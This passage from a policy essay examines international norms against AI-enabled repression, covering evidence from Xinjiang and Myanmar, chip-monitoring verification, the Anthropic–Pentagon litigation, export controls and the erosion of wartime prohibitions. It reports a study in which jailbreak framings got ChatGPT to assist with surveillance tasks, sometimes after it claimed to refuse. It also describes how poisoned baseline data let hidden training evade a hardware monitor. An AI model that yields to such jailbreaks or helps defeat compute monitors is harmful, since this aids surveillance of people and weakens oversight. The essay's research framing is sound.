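Now suppose that outsiders see the system with probability 0.9, because the cameras hang in the street and the police announce what they have bought. If they see it, they can prove that it is repressive with probability only 0.1. The expected loss is then 50 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 4.5, less than half of what the government gains, so it goes ahead. Seeing every system would raise the expected loss only to 5. Deterring the government would require raising the probability of proof from 0.1 to more than 0.22. On these numbers, campaigners should spend their money on establishing what known systems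 do and very little on finding more cameras.

The numbers are invented, and the calculation leaves out a lot. It assumes that other states punish every proven violation. In Syria, investigators proved the use of gas several times, and the government lost far less than the 50 assumed here. If other states acted on only half of the proven cases, the required probability would double to 0.4. The calculation also assumes that they never punish an innocent government. A ruler who expects the same sanctions whether or not he obeys the ban has no reason to obey it.

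Deterrence could strengthen over time, because the chance of exposure accumulates. If the gain of 10 covers the whole life of the system and the chance of exposure is 9 per cent each year, the cumulative chance passes 20 per cent in the third year. But a ruler who expects to lose power without the system will value it at far more than 10, and sanctions mostly hurt other people. Exposure may even help such a ruler, because citizens who know about the cameras are less likely to protest. A secret weapons programme gains no comparable advantage from exposure. The calculation also leaves out leaders who would refuse to use the system because they think it wrong, and a successful norm would produce more of them.

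Inspectors could have a better chance of proving a violation if they had access to police search logs, similar to prison visitors' access to registers. They could draw a random sample of a few hundred facial recognition searches and ask the police for the case file behind each one. The police would have a file for a murder suspect but would find it difficult to explain a search for everyone at a rally. This would work only where the police keep honest logs, and American officers already enter reasons too vague to audit when they search for number plates. Even a government that complied with the norm might refuse to show foreign inspectors the names of suspects and victims.

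### How outsiders have found out

Outsiders know a lot about Xinjiang's police computers, although nobody has inspected them. Some of this information came from government tender documents. Companies need to know roughly what a system must do before they can bid for it, so these documents sometimes reveal a purpose that officials would never announce. ChinaFile, an American online magazine, collected about 76,000 Chinese procurement notices for surveillance equipment for a 2020 investigation called *State of Surveillance*. Most such notices show only that a district wanted cameras or software. But in November 2021 Reuters reported on a tender from Henan province for a system that would track journalists and foreign students. It would sort journalists into red, yellow and green categories, with red for those of most concern. Governments can cut off access to these documents, however, and China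 has since made many official databases harder to reach from abroad.

Human Rights Watch had Cure53, a security company in Berlin, reverse engineer the Xinjiang police app. The analysts could learn what the app's designers wanted without entering Xinjiang, but they could not examine the programs that generated the alerts, which ran on police servers.

Leaked files filled part of that gap. In December 2020 Human Rights Watch described a leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu, a prefecture in Xinjiang, that gave the reasons for their detention. The platform had flagged one woman for "links to sensitive countries" because she had received calls from her sister's foreign number. This is close to ideal evidence because it connects an innocent act to a computer's alert and a detention. But leaks depend on luck, and an accused government can deny that they are real. China's embassy in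 London dismissed the China Cables, an earlier leak, as fabrication.

Satellite images make detention camps harder to deny. In August 2018 a Chinese official told a UN committee that Xinjiang had no re-education centres. Researchers were already publishing images of new compounds with watchtowers and high walls, and in October the regional government gave the camps a legal basis and described them as vocational training. Journalists at BuzzFeed News later found more sites by checking other maps for places that the Chinese mapping service Baidu had covered with blank squares. By September 2020 the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a research organisation, had identified more than 380 suspected detention sites.

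Satellite images forced the government to change its story and admit that the buildings existed, but not that the people inside were innocent. Images also cannot reveal an algorithm, so the case against the police platform relied on the lists and the app's code as well as evidence of the camps. Without the camps, it would have been much weaker. If a government used surveillance to keep people quiet and imprisoned few of them, satellite images would show no sign of the repression.

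Myanmar is a more typical case. Human Rights Myanmar's *Myanmar's repressive use of AI to counter "terrorism"* (2025), a submission to the UN, describes how the army has combined census records on up to 51 million people with fingerprints, face scans, phone registrations and hotel guest lists. Employees and contractors who reveal anything about the project can be charged under a 1923 secrecy law or a 2014 counter-terrorism law. The submission attributes at least 1,657 arrests between March and May 2025 to AI-powered targeting, a figure that comes from local media. It lists most of the AI functions it describes for each database only as "potential". The databases and the arrests are well attested, but it is much less clear how often an algorithm, rather than an informer or an ordinary identity check, led the police to someone.

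AI companies are a new source of evidence because they can examine what customers ask their models to do. In February 2025 OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts, probably based in China, whose users had asked ChatGPT to help debug a tool for monitoring social media. The users said the tool sent reports about protests in Western countries to the Chinese authorities. In October OpenAI reported that another user, apparently connected to a Chinese government body, had asked for help with a proposal for a "High-Risk Uyghur-Related Inflow Warning Model", which would compare transport bookings with police records. Users describe their purpose to get a useful answer, so these requests are better evidence of intent than a camera or a chip.

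Such reports cover only what passes through the company's own models. OpenAI knew about the social media tool only because its makers had used ChatGPT to fix their code. Its investigators thought the tool itself ran on Llama, a model that Meta lets anyone download. OpenAI could not show that anyone had built the system for tracking Uyghurs. A company also chooses which cases to publish, and may be slower to expose a government that is a large customer than the government of a country where it does no business. It finds these cases by analysing its customers' conversations, which people worried about surveillance may not want to encourage.

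### Whether chips could reveal the purpose

Several research groups want to verify AI agreements by monitoring chips. The United Nations brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), written by the organisation's science advisers, calls monitoring computing power one of the most promising ways to check what AI developers do. Chips are physical objects, and the most capable systems need many of them. These proposals mostly concern dangerous AI development, but a treaty against repression might use the same methods.

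*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out the most detailed scheme. An operator would declare what its chips were doing. Verifiers would check that the declaration was accurate, that the work followed the rules, that the operator's known data centres did nothing else, and that it had no hidden ones. The scheme combines six sources of evidence: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between them, sensors that measure quantities such as power use, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence work. If an operator fools one source, another may still catch it. Most of the hardware for this doesn't exist yet or needs much more testing. The scheme covers only operations that use thousands of advanced chips for several months.

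That threshold probably excludes most of the repression described so far. The police in Xinjiang decided whom to detain by simple rules, which an ordinary server can apply. More ambitious surveillance, such as transcribing every conversation in a city, might exceed it. If ten million people each talk for two hours a day, the police have 20 million hours of speech to process daily. A chip that transcribes 200 times faster than people talk can handle 4,800 hours a day, so the job would take about 4,200 chips. If better software made transcription ten times faster, about 420 chips would be enough, and the operation would fall below the threshold. Analysing the transcripts would take more chips, but the police could use fewer by analysing only the transcripts that contained certain words.

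Baker and colleagues acknowledge that, even above the threshold, it is a "large leap" from locating a data centre to finding out what it does. Kimpson (2026) tested one way of making that leap in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*. He clamped a sensor to the power supply of a single Nvidia chip and recorded 23.4 hours of electric current while the chip was idle, answering queries or training a small model. He then fitted a detector to the permitted work alone (idling and answering queries) and used it to look for departures from that pattern. The detector caught all 188 episodes of training he had hidden among the queries, with a typical delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

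A dishonest government could exploit a weakness in the method. The verifier must first record what permitted work looks like on the operator's own chips, and the operator could secretly train a model during the recording. When Kimpson added about a minute and a half of training to roughly half an hour of the recordings used to set the alarm threshold, the detector stopped flagging one kind of hidden training and gave no sign that anything was wrong.

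For repression, though, the main problem is that the detector can tell training from answering queries but probably can't tell what the queries are for. Face-matching software works the same way for a lost child as for a dissident, so the current should look the same too. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) discusses rules that would make cloud companies verify their customers' identity and record their stated purpose, but a police ministry would state that its purpose was public safety.

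To learn the real purpose, a verifier would have to examine the queries, perhaps with a second AI system that looked for forbidden requests. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) observes that oversight becomes more intrusive once regulators have to learn what people use computing power for. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, makes the same point about monitoring individual queries, which directly affects users' privacy. A treaty against mass surveillance would defeat its own purpose if it required somebody to read everyone's conversations with chatbots. Verifiers could limit themselves to computers run by the police, but they would have to rely on the police to identify those computers.

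Checking a system's properties is more promising than checking its purpose. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes secure hardware that issues a receipt for each piece of work. A receipt could prove that a particular model had answered a query and that safeguards against certain uses had been switched on, without disclosing the query. This would suit a narrow ban on software that sorts faces by ethnicity, because the verifier would only need to confirm that the police were running an approved model without that function. It would work much less well for a ban on suppressing dissent, because police could use an approved model to search for dissidents.

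Even this depends on the government's cooperation. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) judge that states can't yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but could after about five years of serious effort. They stress that transparency must be traded off against security, because states fear that inspections will expose their secrets, and they note that proving something did *not* happen is particularly hard. Ansari rated twenty ways of overseeing AI in use and found that fifteen were already supported by some commercial technology, but that none was adequate against a highly capable state that operated the AI itself. These findings are compatible, because Harack and colleagues describe what governments could build if they wanted to be checked, whereas Ansari's hardest case is a government that wants to cheat, which is the usual situation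 with repression.

Whistleblowers and interviews need the least new technology of Baker and colleagues' six sources. They are also the most useful for establishing purpose, because an engineer knows whether the "persons of interest" in a database are thieves or bloggers. But whistleblowers face more danger here than when they report a forbidden training run and embarrass an employer. Someone who reports a surveillance system in Myanmar may go to prison, and the system itself may help the police identify them.

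### Whether monitoring changes how governments repress

Better detection can also lead governments to choose methods that are harder to detect. Rejali found this when he traced the history of particular torture techniques. *Civic power and violence* (Rejali, 2004) explains that dictators generally had no interest in torture that left no marks, since scars frighten other people. Police in democracies had to worry about journalists, judges and doctors, so they favoured methods such as electric shocks, forced standing and sleep deprivation, because a prisoner with no injuries to show has trouble convincing anyone. As human rights groups began to monitor the whole world from the 1970s, authoritarian governments adopted these methods too.

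Surveillance could be a similar substitute. A government that foreigners criticise for its political prisoners might release some of them and watch everyone more closely. Something like this may have happened in East Germany. Steinert (2022), in *The Impact of Domestic Surveillance on Political Imprisonment*, used Stasi records from the 1980s, when the Stasi had one informer for every 89 people. In counties where it had more informers for each person under investigation, it imprisoned fewer people for political reasons the following year. It also made more use there of what it called "decomposition", in which officers sent anonymous love letters to break up marriages, damaged careers, and moved things around in people's flats to make them doubt their own minds.

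Steinert's explanation is different from Rejali's. He argues that a regime determined to eliminate all opposition will lock up people it is unsure about, so better information lets it arrest fewer people. It can then be discreet, because citizens already assume that the secret police will catch them. His test does not involve outside monitoring. The Stasi also placed its informers where it expected trouble, and Steinert's adjustment for the number of known opponents in each county may not fully account for this.

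Other evidence suggests that digital repression adds to physical repression instead of replacing it. *Digital Repression in Autocracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, 2020) compared dictatorships and found that those that relied more on digital repression also used more torture and imprisonment. It concludes that the new tools make the old ones more effective. Xu likewise found more political prisoners in Chinese counties with digital surveillance. The 2020 comparison counts censorship and internet shutdowns as digital repression, as well as AI, so it doesn't isolate the effect of cameras or facial recognition. Still, together with the arrests in Myanmar and the internments in Xinjiang, it makes it unlikely that surveillance generally replaces physical repression, and surveillance seems to help governments arrest people at least as often as it makes arrests unnecessary.

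Digital surveillance may be replacing informers. *The Social Costs of Digital vs. In-Person Surveillance* (Xu, 2020) reports a survey experiment with more than 500 students at two Chinese universities, in which digital surveillance did less damage than in-person surveillance to people's trust in each other and in the government.

The kind of substitution Rejali describes is easier to see in how China detains people. In December 2019, after two years of foreign criticism, officials announced that everyone in the Xinjiang camps had "graduated". Satellite images showed that the authorities had removed fences and watchtowers from dozens of sites. But the Australian researchers also found new construction at 61 others, about half of them high-security. Many former detainees received formal prison sentences. A prison system with judges and case files looks more normal than a camp, and outsiders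 find it harder to condemn without knowing the details of each case.

Rejali sees some hope in leaders' use of torture that leaves no marks, because leaders who hide what they do must fear public criticism. By that test, the norm against AI-enabled repression is still weak, since many governments advertise their surveillance cameras. If governments began to hide the cameras, investigators would find violations harder to detect, but campaigners would have some evidence that governments had started to feel ashamed.

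## Refusal by AI companies and limits on exports

A company that builds a surveillance system often knows what the customer wants it for, which outside investigators may never be able to prove. It could refuse to sell even if no government would forbid the sale. Polaroid eventually did this in South Africa. In 1970 two of its American employees, Caroline Hunter and Ken Williams, discovered that the South African authorities were using its instant cameras to take photographs for the passbooks that Black people had to carry. They organised a boycott, and in 1971 Polaroid stopped selling to the South African government. Its local distributor secretly kept supplying officials until a newspaper exposed the sales in November 1977, and Polaroid then left the country. Three months later the United States banned exports to South Africa's police and armed forces. But a government that wants photographs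 can buy another company's cameras, and the pass laws lasted until 1986.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) is the most detailed public account of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. In it, Judge Rita Lin set out facts that both sides mostly accepted. American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in 2024. By January 2026 Anthropic's terms allowed the military more uses than ordinary customers, including offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. But the terms had always forbidden mass surveillance of Americans and the use of Claude in fully autonomous weapons, which attack without a human decision. The Pentagon did not object at first. It gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and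 in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

That autumn Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic removed most of them but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Amodei argued in emails that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that legislators had not written existing law with AI surveillance in mind. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

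Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would declare it a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from the government and its contractors. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin later remarked that the first threat implied the company was a danger to national security, while the second implied it was essential to national security. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

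The next afternoon President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. His formal designation of 3 March relied on a 2010 law that lets the secretary exclude a supplier if an adversary might sabotage military computer systems. Government lawyers later interpreted the measure much more narrowly. They told the court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. Negotiations also continued after the designation. The day after Hegseth signed it, his under secretary Emil Michael wrote to Amodei about the draft contract, "I think we are very close here."

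The Pentagon's main argument is that elected government, not vendors, should decide how the armed forces use what they buy. Voters can remove a president or a member of Congress, but not Anthropic's managers. Michigan Public's *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban* (2026) quotes the department's statement that it "will not allow a vendor to insert itself into the chain of command". Michael also said that in December 2025 Anthropic had offered to make exceptions to its limits, but only if officials called the company to ask when they needed one. Waiting for the company to answer would be impractical for a commander in the middle of an operation.

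This is a good reason for the Pentagon to choose a supplier that accepts its terms, but a weaker reason to punish one that doesn't, because the government can still buy the same thing elsewhere. The argument also depends on the law already forbidding whatever voters would want forbidden, and American law has large gaps on surveillance.

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had used two different laws against it. In California, Lin suspended the measures on 26 March and gave her final ruling on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech by retaliating against Anthropic for criticising it in public. She also found that it had violated the Fifth Amendment by giving the company no chance to respond beforehand, and that the designation broke the 2010 law because officials had no real evidence that Anthropic would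 sabotage anything. She rejected Anthropic's claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers.

Lin did not order the Pentagon to accept Anthropic's limits or to keep buying from it. She called the department "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice", and it may still end its contracts with Anthropic by lawful means. Nor did she rule on whether mass surveillance or autonomous weapons are legal. Guariglia (2026), in *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic*, points out that she left open whether a company's choices about how people use its technology are protected speech. Her ruling therefore protects a company that criticises the government in public, but not its sales.

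The case in Washington, over a separate designation under a 2018 law on supply-chain security, went the other way. On 25 September the federal appeals court there upheld the designation by two votes to one. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that the designation bars the military and its contractors from using Claude. The majority found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because of the company's opinions about regulating AI. They held that the president and the secretary "must determine how best to balance the competing risks".

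On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court had not yet decided on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would agree to do so, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018. In California, both sides agreed to pause the government's appeal against Lin's March order until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Congress could make some of this litigation unnecessary by passing a defence bill, under discussion in July, that would forbid the Pentagon to designate an American company as a risk for declining contract terms (*Dispatch from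 Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment*, 2026).

The two courts also emphasised different facts about how much control Anthropic has over Claude. Lin found that the company's limits on military use existed only in the contract. After delivering a model, Anthropic couldn't alter it, shut it down or see what officials asked it to do. If an agency had used Claude to sort through Americans' location records, Anthropic would probably never have known. The Washington judges stressed that the company also builds restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Lin had discussed one such case, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and attributed the refusals to the agency's use of the ordinary commercial version. Training a model to refuse can prevent uses that a contract can only forbid, but it also makes the model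 look less reliable to a military customer, which puts suppliers under pressure to accept limits they can't enforce.

Refusal was also expensive. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it. The company told the court that the full measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, far more than the Pentagon agreement was worth. Most smaller companies could not take that risk, and they may now prefer not to raise the subject.

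### What other companies accept

OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's punishment, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). OpenAI said that it too opposed domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, but its contract allowed the Pentagon to use its models for all lawful purposes. Within days, after protests from users and employees, the two sides added a clause that bars officials from intentionally using the models to monitor Americans, even with personal data bought from brokers. The clause restricts the use of purchased data more than the law does, but the word "intentionally" could still allow an agency to collect Americans' messages while monitoring someone else.

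In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater," though he was writing about a competitor that had just gained from Anthropic's loss. He may have been too harsh, because Anthropic's refusal had drawn so much attention to surveillance that OpenAI had to improve its own terms, a better result than Anthropic got in its own negotiations.

The other large suppliers also accepted some version of the Pentagon's formula. Elon Musk's xAI agreed in February 2026 to let the military use its Grok models on classified systems for any lawful purpose. Google reportedly did the same in April. Its contract reportedly includes a statement that its AI is not intended for domestic mass surveillance, but gives Google no right to veto lawful operations. In May the Pentagon announced similar agreements with several companies, including Microsoft.

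These companies often set stricter rules for ordinary customers than for the military. OpenAI's October 2025 usage policy prohibits social scoring and live facial recognition by police in public places, in language close to the EU's AI Act. European law may have influenced what people can do with ChatGPT in countries that have no such law, although OpenAI could change its policy at any time. Google's policy forbids customers to track or monitor people without their consent, but in February 2025 Google dropped a 2018 pledge not to build surveillance technology that violates internationally accepted norms. xAI's January 2025 policy is much shorter and relies mainly on customers to obey the law and avoid harming people.

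Microsoft has enforced a limit on how a government's security services use its technology. In August 2025 the *Guardian* and two partner publications reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. After investigating, Microsoft cut off the unit's access to some storage and AI services in September, saying it did not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians. It could do this because the unit depended on Microsoft's data centres. But it acted only after journalists had found the recordings, and the *Guardian* reported that the unit had already moved them and planned to use Amazon's servers instead.

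In June 2020, during the protests over the murder of George Floyd by a Minneapolis police officer, three technology companies restricted police access to their facial recognition software within four days. IBM said it would stop offering general-purpose facial recognition. Amazon suspended police use of its Rekognition software for a year, and Microsoft promised not to sell facial recognition to American police departments until a federal law regulated it.

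Congress still hasn't passed such a law. Amazon extended its suspension indefinitely in 2021, and in 2024 Microsoft explicitly barred American police departments from using its OpenAI service for facial recognition. IBM's withdrawal was less complete, since in 2023 it took a contract to develop a British government biometrics system that included facial recognition. American police bought the technology from other companies. Clearview AI, which had copied billions of photographs from the internet without permission, told the BBC in 2023 that police had used its software for almost a million searches. IBM, Amazon and Microsoft had never been the main suppliers of facial recognition to the police, so leaving the market cost them little and barely affected the police.

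### Whether ChatGPT helps with surveillance

A usage policy also does little if the model helps with the tasks the policy prohibits. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, an October study by Hussain (2026) with Nicholas Vincent, tested this on the free public version of ChatGPT. The 110 requests covered seven kinds of task, such as planning camera networks, writing surveillance code, profiling individuals and guessing people's private characteristics. Half were in plain language, and half were "jailbreaks", which disguise a request to get round a model's safeguards, for example by presenting it as fiction or as an official exercise. The researchers made each request in a new session, without logging in, and read every answer themselves.

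ChatGPT gave substantial help with 33 of the 55 plain requests. When the researchers repeated the other 22 with a standard jailbreak phrase in front, it helped with eight more. It also helped with 40 of the 55 disguised requests, and 35 of those 40 answers contained neither a warning about law or ethics nor a less intrusive alternative. ChatGPT helped most often with requests that combined several kinds of surveillance, such as designing a social credit system, giving substantial help with 11 of 12. It helped with 80 per cent of requests about planning surveillance infrastructure and 44 per cent of those about disinformation and censorship, the lowest share. In a few cases it said it was refusing and then supplied part of what was requested.

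These percentages do not show how often ChatGPT would help a typical person who wanted to spy on others, because the researchers developed their requests by trying them on ChatGPT and chose jailbreak methods that had worked in early trials. The disguised requests also covered different tasks from the plain ones, so the difference between 40 and 33 per cent doesn't measure how well jailbreaks work. The researchers did not test other companies' chatbots. Their ratings of the answers seem sound, though, because two AI models' ratings of the same answers matched theirs in 85 to 96 per cent of cases.

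Some of the plain requests had legitimate uses, such as a facial recognition system for several cameras, which an airport might want, and a system for monitoring drivers for fatigue. If OpenAI made ChatGPT refuse everything that could help with surveillance, it would also turn away many customers who had done nothing wrong. ChatGPT's help matters less to China's Ministry of Public Security, which has its own engineers, than to a small police force or an employer that cannot afford a programmer.

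### Export controls

Governments can also stop companies from selling surveillance technology abroad. The main American tool is the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that cannot receive American technology without a licence. In October 2019 the Commerce Department added 28 Chinese organisations because of the repression in Xinjiang. They included the region's police and the surveillance companies Hikvision, Dahua, SenseTime and Megvii. In 2023 the department confirmed in its rules that it could list organisations to protect human rights.

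The Entity List limits what these companies can buy from the United States but not what they can sell to other countries. Hikvision, the largest maker of surveillance cameras, increased its revenue from about 58 billion yuan in 2019 to about 92 billion in 2024, though it might have grown faster without the restrictions.

Listing had more effect on Sandvine, a Canadian company that depended on Western technology and customers. Egypt had used Sandvine's network equipment to block news websites and target activists. The Commerce Department listed Sandvine in February 2024 and removed it that October, after the company changed its leadership, left 32 countries and promised to leave 24 more. The case is probably the best evidence that export controls can change how a surveillance company behaves, but no Chinese supplier is as vulnerable to them.

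Governments also bargain with export controls. In September 2025 the Commerce Department extended the Entity List's restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed companies, which closed a loophole. Six weeks later it suspended the extension for a year as part of a trade truce with China. In January 2026 it relaxed its rules on selling China some of Nvidia's advanced AI chips. Those rules mainly targeted China's armed forces and AI industry, but the police could also use such chips.

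The European Union's 2021 dual-use regulation addresses repression more directly by controlling exports of "cyber-surveillance items", which it defines as products specially designed for covert surveillance of people through information and telecommunications systems. Companies always need a licence to export products on the EU's control list. They also need one for other cyber-surveillance products if the authorities tell them that the buyer may use these for internal repression or serious human rights violations. A company that discovers such a risk through its own checks must report it.

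The word "covert" leaves it unclear how far the regulation applies to visible cameras. Under guidelines the European Commission issued in 2024, software for recognising faces in stored footage could fall under the rules, but exporters have to judge each product separately. The AI Act does not stop European companies from exporting systems that it forbids them to sell at home. Amnesty International reported in 2020 that French, Swedish and Dutch companies had sold surveillance technology to Chinese public bodies, including police.

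Some governments have combined export controls on spyware with limits on their own purchases of it. Under President Biden's order of March 2023, a company that sold spyware to abusive governments risked losing American federal agencies as customers. The Commerce Department had already put NSO on the Entity List, and in July 2023 it added companies linked to Intellexa, the maker of the rival spyware Predator. In March 2024 the Treasury imposed financial sanctions on Intellexa's founder.

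The voluntary code of April 2025 came out of the Pall Mall Process, which Britain and France launched in February 2024. Under it, governments should control exports of hacking tools, supervise their own use of them and help victims. Greece and Hungary supported the code despite spyware scandals of their own, but Israel, where the spyware companies NSO and Paragon began, did not. Because governments can endorse the code without changing much, it is unlikely to restrain the worst abusers of these tools.

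The American spyware measures have weakened since then. In October 2025 NSO confirmed that American investors had bought control of the company, which has lobbied to be removed from the Entity List. In December the Treasury lifted its sanctions on three people connected with Intellexa. The Trump administration also revived the Paragon contract. It did not have to repeal the 2023 order to do so, because the order lets agencies buy a product if officials judge that it is neither a security risk nor a tool of foreign abuse.

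Western export controls also cannot stop China's sales. In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), Beraja and colleagues counted 201 facial recognition export deals by Chinese companies and 128 by American companies. Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to buy surveillance AI from China, particularly in years of domestic unrest. The economists found no such pattern in these countries' purchases from the United States, or in their purchases of other advanced Chinese technology.

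The timing suggests that unrest led governments to look for surveillance systems, and that Beijing wasn't simply pushing its technology on them. These governments may prefer Chinese companies because they charge less, offer loans or ask fewer questions, but the trade figures don't show which of these reasons applies. The figures do suggest that refusal by American companies could have some effect. If the United States was the second-largest exporter, its companies supplied a good share of the market, and if they had refused to sell, some of their customers might have had to accept a worse or more expensive system.

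### Rival suppliers and open-weight models

The effect of a refusal depends on what the customer can use instead. Hegseth could threaten Anthropic because other American companies were willing to accept his terms. Google withdrew from Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, after its employees protested. Its contract ended in 2019, but Hussain notes that the programme continued without the company.

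A company with a clear technical lead has more influence. In April 2026, weeks after the president had told every agency to stop using Anthropic's products, the company announced a new model, Mythos. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California cites news reports that the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, had begun to use it. Senior White House officials also met Amodei to discuss working together. The government evidently did not think a competitor's model would do as well. Anthropic might have been able to use such a lead to bargain over surveillance, but only until other companies caught up.

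Refusals by nearly all the established suppliers of execution drugs made executions in the United States harder for years. In 2011 the only American manufacturer of a widely used anaesthetic stopped making it, the EU restricted exports of such drugs for executions, and other companies began to refuse sales to prisons. American states carried out 46 executions in 2010 and only 20 in 2016, although court rulings and falling public support also contributed to the decline. But the refusals didn't persuade every state to give up executions. Some then bought drugs from small pharmacies whose names they kept secret, and a few adopted other methods, such as nitrogen gas. American states executed 47 people in 2025.

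Software is much easier to replace than drugs, because anyone can copy it. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained model, so a government can download it and run it on its own computers. The developer can't see what the government does with it or cut off access. Licences offer little protection. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted Meta's Llama model for military use, although Meta's terms prohibited this. The best open-weight models now come from China and are some months behind the best closed models.

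That delay hardly matters for much of repression. The Xinjiang police platform used simple rules to choose whom to detain, and many companies sell face-matching software. To transcribe the conversations in Amodei's example, a government could start with Whisper, a speech recognition model that OpenAI released publicly in 2022. The best models would be most useful for analysing the transcripts and working out who was loyal to whom. Even if every leading company refused to help with that, a government with enough chips and engineers could wait a few months and use a model that no company could withdraw.

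## How established prohibitions weakened

Suppliers probably can't keep AI tools from a determined government, so a ban on AI-enabled repression would last only as long as governments chose to observe it. Governments have abandoned or narrowed several earlier prohibitions, including some that were clearer and better established than any proposed for AI.

### Three rules in the Second World War

Jeffrey Legro's *Which Norms Matter?* (1997) compares what happened to three interwar rules restricting submarine attacks on merchant ships, the bombing of cities, and the use of gas. Many of the same governments went to war under all three, so a general respect or contempt for law can't explain why the rules fared so differently.

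The rule on submarine warfare was precise. Under a protocol that Germany joined in 1936, a submarine could not normally sink a merchant ship until it had put the passengers and crew in a place of safety. Lifeboats counted as a place of safety only if the weather was good enough and land or another ship was close by. On 3 September 1939, the day Britain declared war, a German submarine torpedoed the liner *Athenia* without warning and killed more than a hundred people. The submarine's captain had disobeyed orders, but over the following weeks the German navy persuaded Hitler to lift one restriction after another. The United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

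The rule on bombing was much weaker than the rule on gas. Lawyers had drafted a code in 1923, but no government adopted it. Germany bombed Warsaw in the first weeks of World War II. Yet Britain and Germany held back from bombing each other's cities until May 1940, and they never used gas against each other.

Legro rated each norm by how specific it was, how long it had lasted and how widely governments accepted it. By these standards the submarine rule should have outlasted the bombing rule, but it collapsed first. He found that military organisations' culture, meaning their settled beliefs about how to fight, explained the outcome better. German naval officers had concluded from the First World War that submarines were for sinking merchant ships, so they planned for that and pressed for permission to do it. The British navy still thought mainly in terms of battleships and had made few plans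 for submarine attacks on trade, and Britain kept to the rule for longer.

In the air the roles were reversed, because the Royal Air Force had built its identity around bombing the enemy's homeland, while the German air force concentrated more on supporting the army. As a result, more British officers wanted to start bombing, even though Germany had more bombers and Britain had good reason to fear retaliation. No major army had made poison gas central to its plans, so hardly any generals pressed to use it.

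Schelling's argument for clear lines explains how armies could recognise a limit on gas. Legro's comparison shows that a clear limit can still fail if the organisation that has to observe it has prepared to do what the limit forbids. This is compatible with norms having an effect, since Price and Tannenwald argue that the stigma against gas helped keep it out of military plans in the first place. Norms may often work through an organisation's culture.

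Police forces and security services are the organisations that matter for AI-enabled repression. Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese police departments hired fewer people after buying facial recognition, and a force that has replaced patrols with cameras will find it hard to give the cameras up. It would be easier to ban a tool before officers have trained with it, planned around it and earned promotions by using it.

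Some American cities banned facial recognition after their police had begun to use it, and the results fit Legro's account. San Francisco's 2019 ban was clear enough, but the *Washington Post* reported in May 2024 that the city's police had since asked other agencies to run at least five searches for them. Police in Austin, Texas, had received the results of at least 13 searches despite a similar ban. New Orleans banned the technology in December 2020, then allowed it again for investigating violent crime in July 2022, after murders had risen. In May 2025 the *Post* reported that the police there had also been receiving live alerts from a private network of more than 200 cameras, which went well beyond the new exception. The police in these cities were looking for criminal suspects, not dissidents, but the cases show how a police force can get around a ban without anyone repealing it.

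### Torture after 2001

The ban on torture should have been harder to weaken than a rule on submarine warfare, because it had no exception for war or emergencies and the United States had made torture abroad a crime in 1994. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American officials who wanted harsher interrogations therefore asked lawyers what counted as torture.

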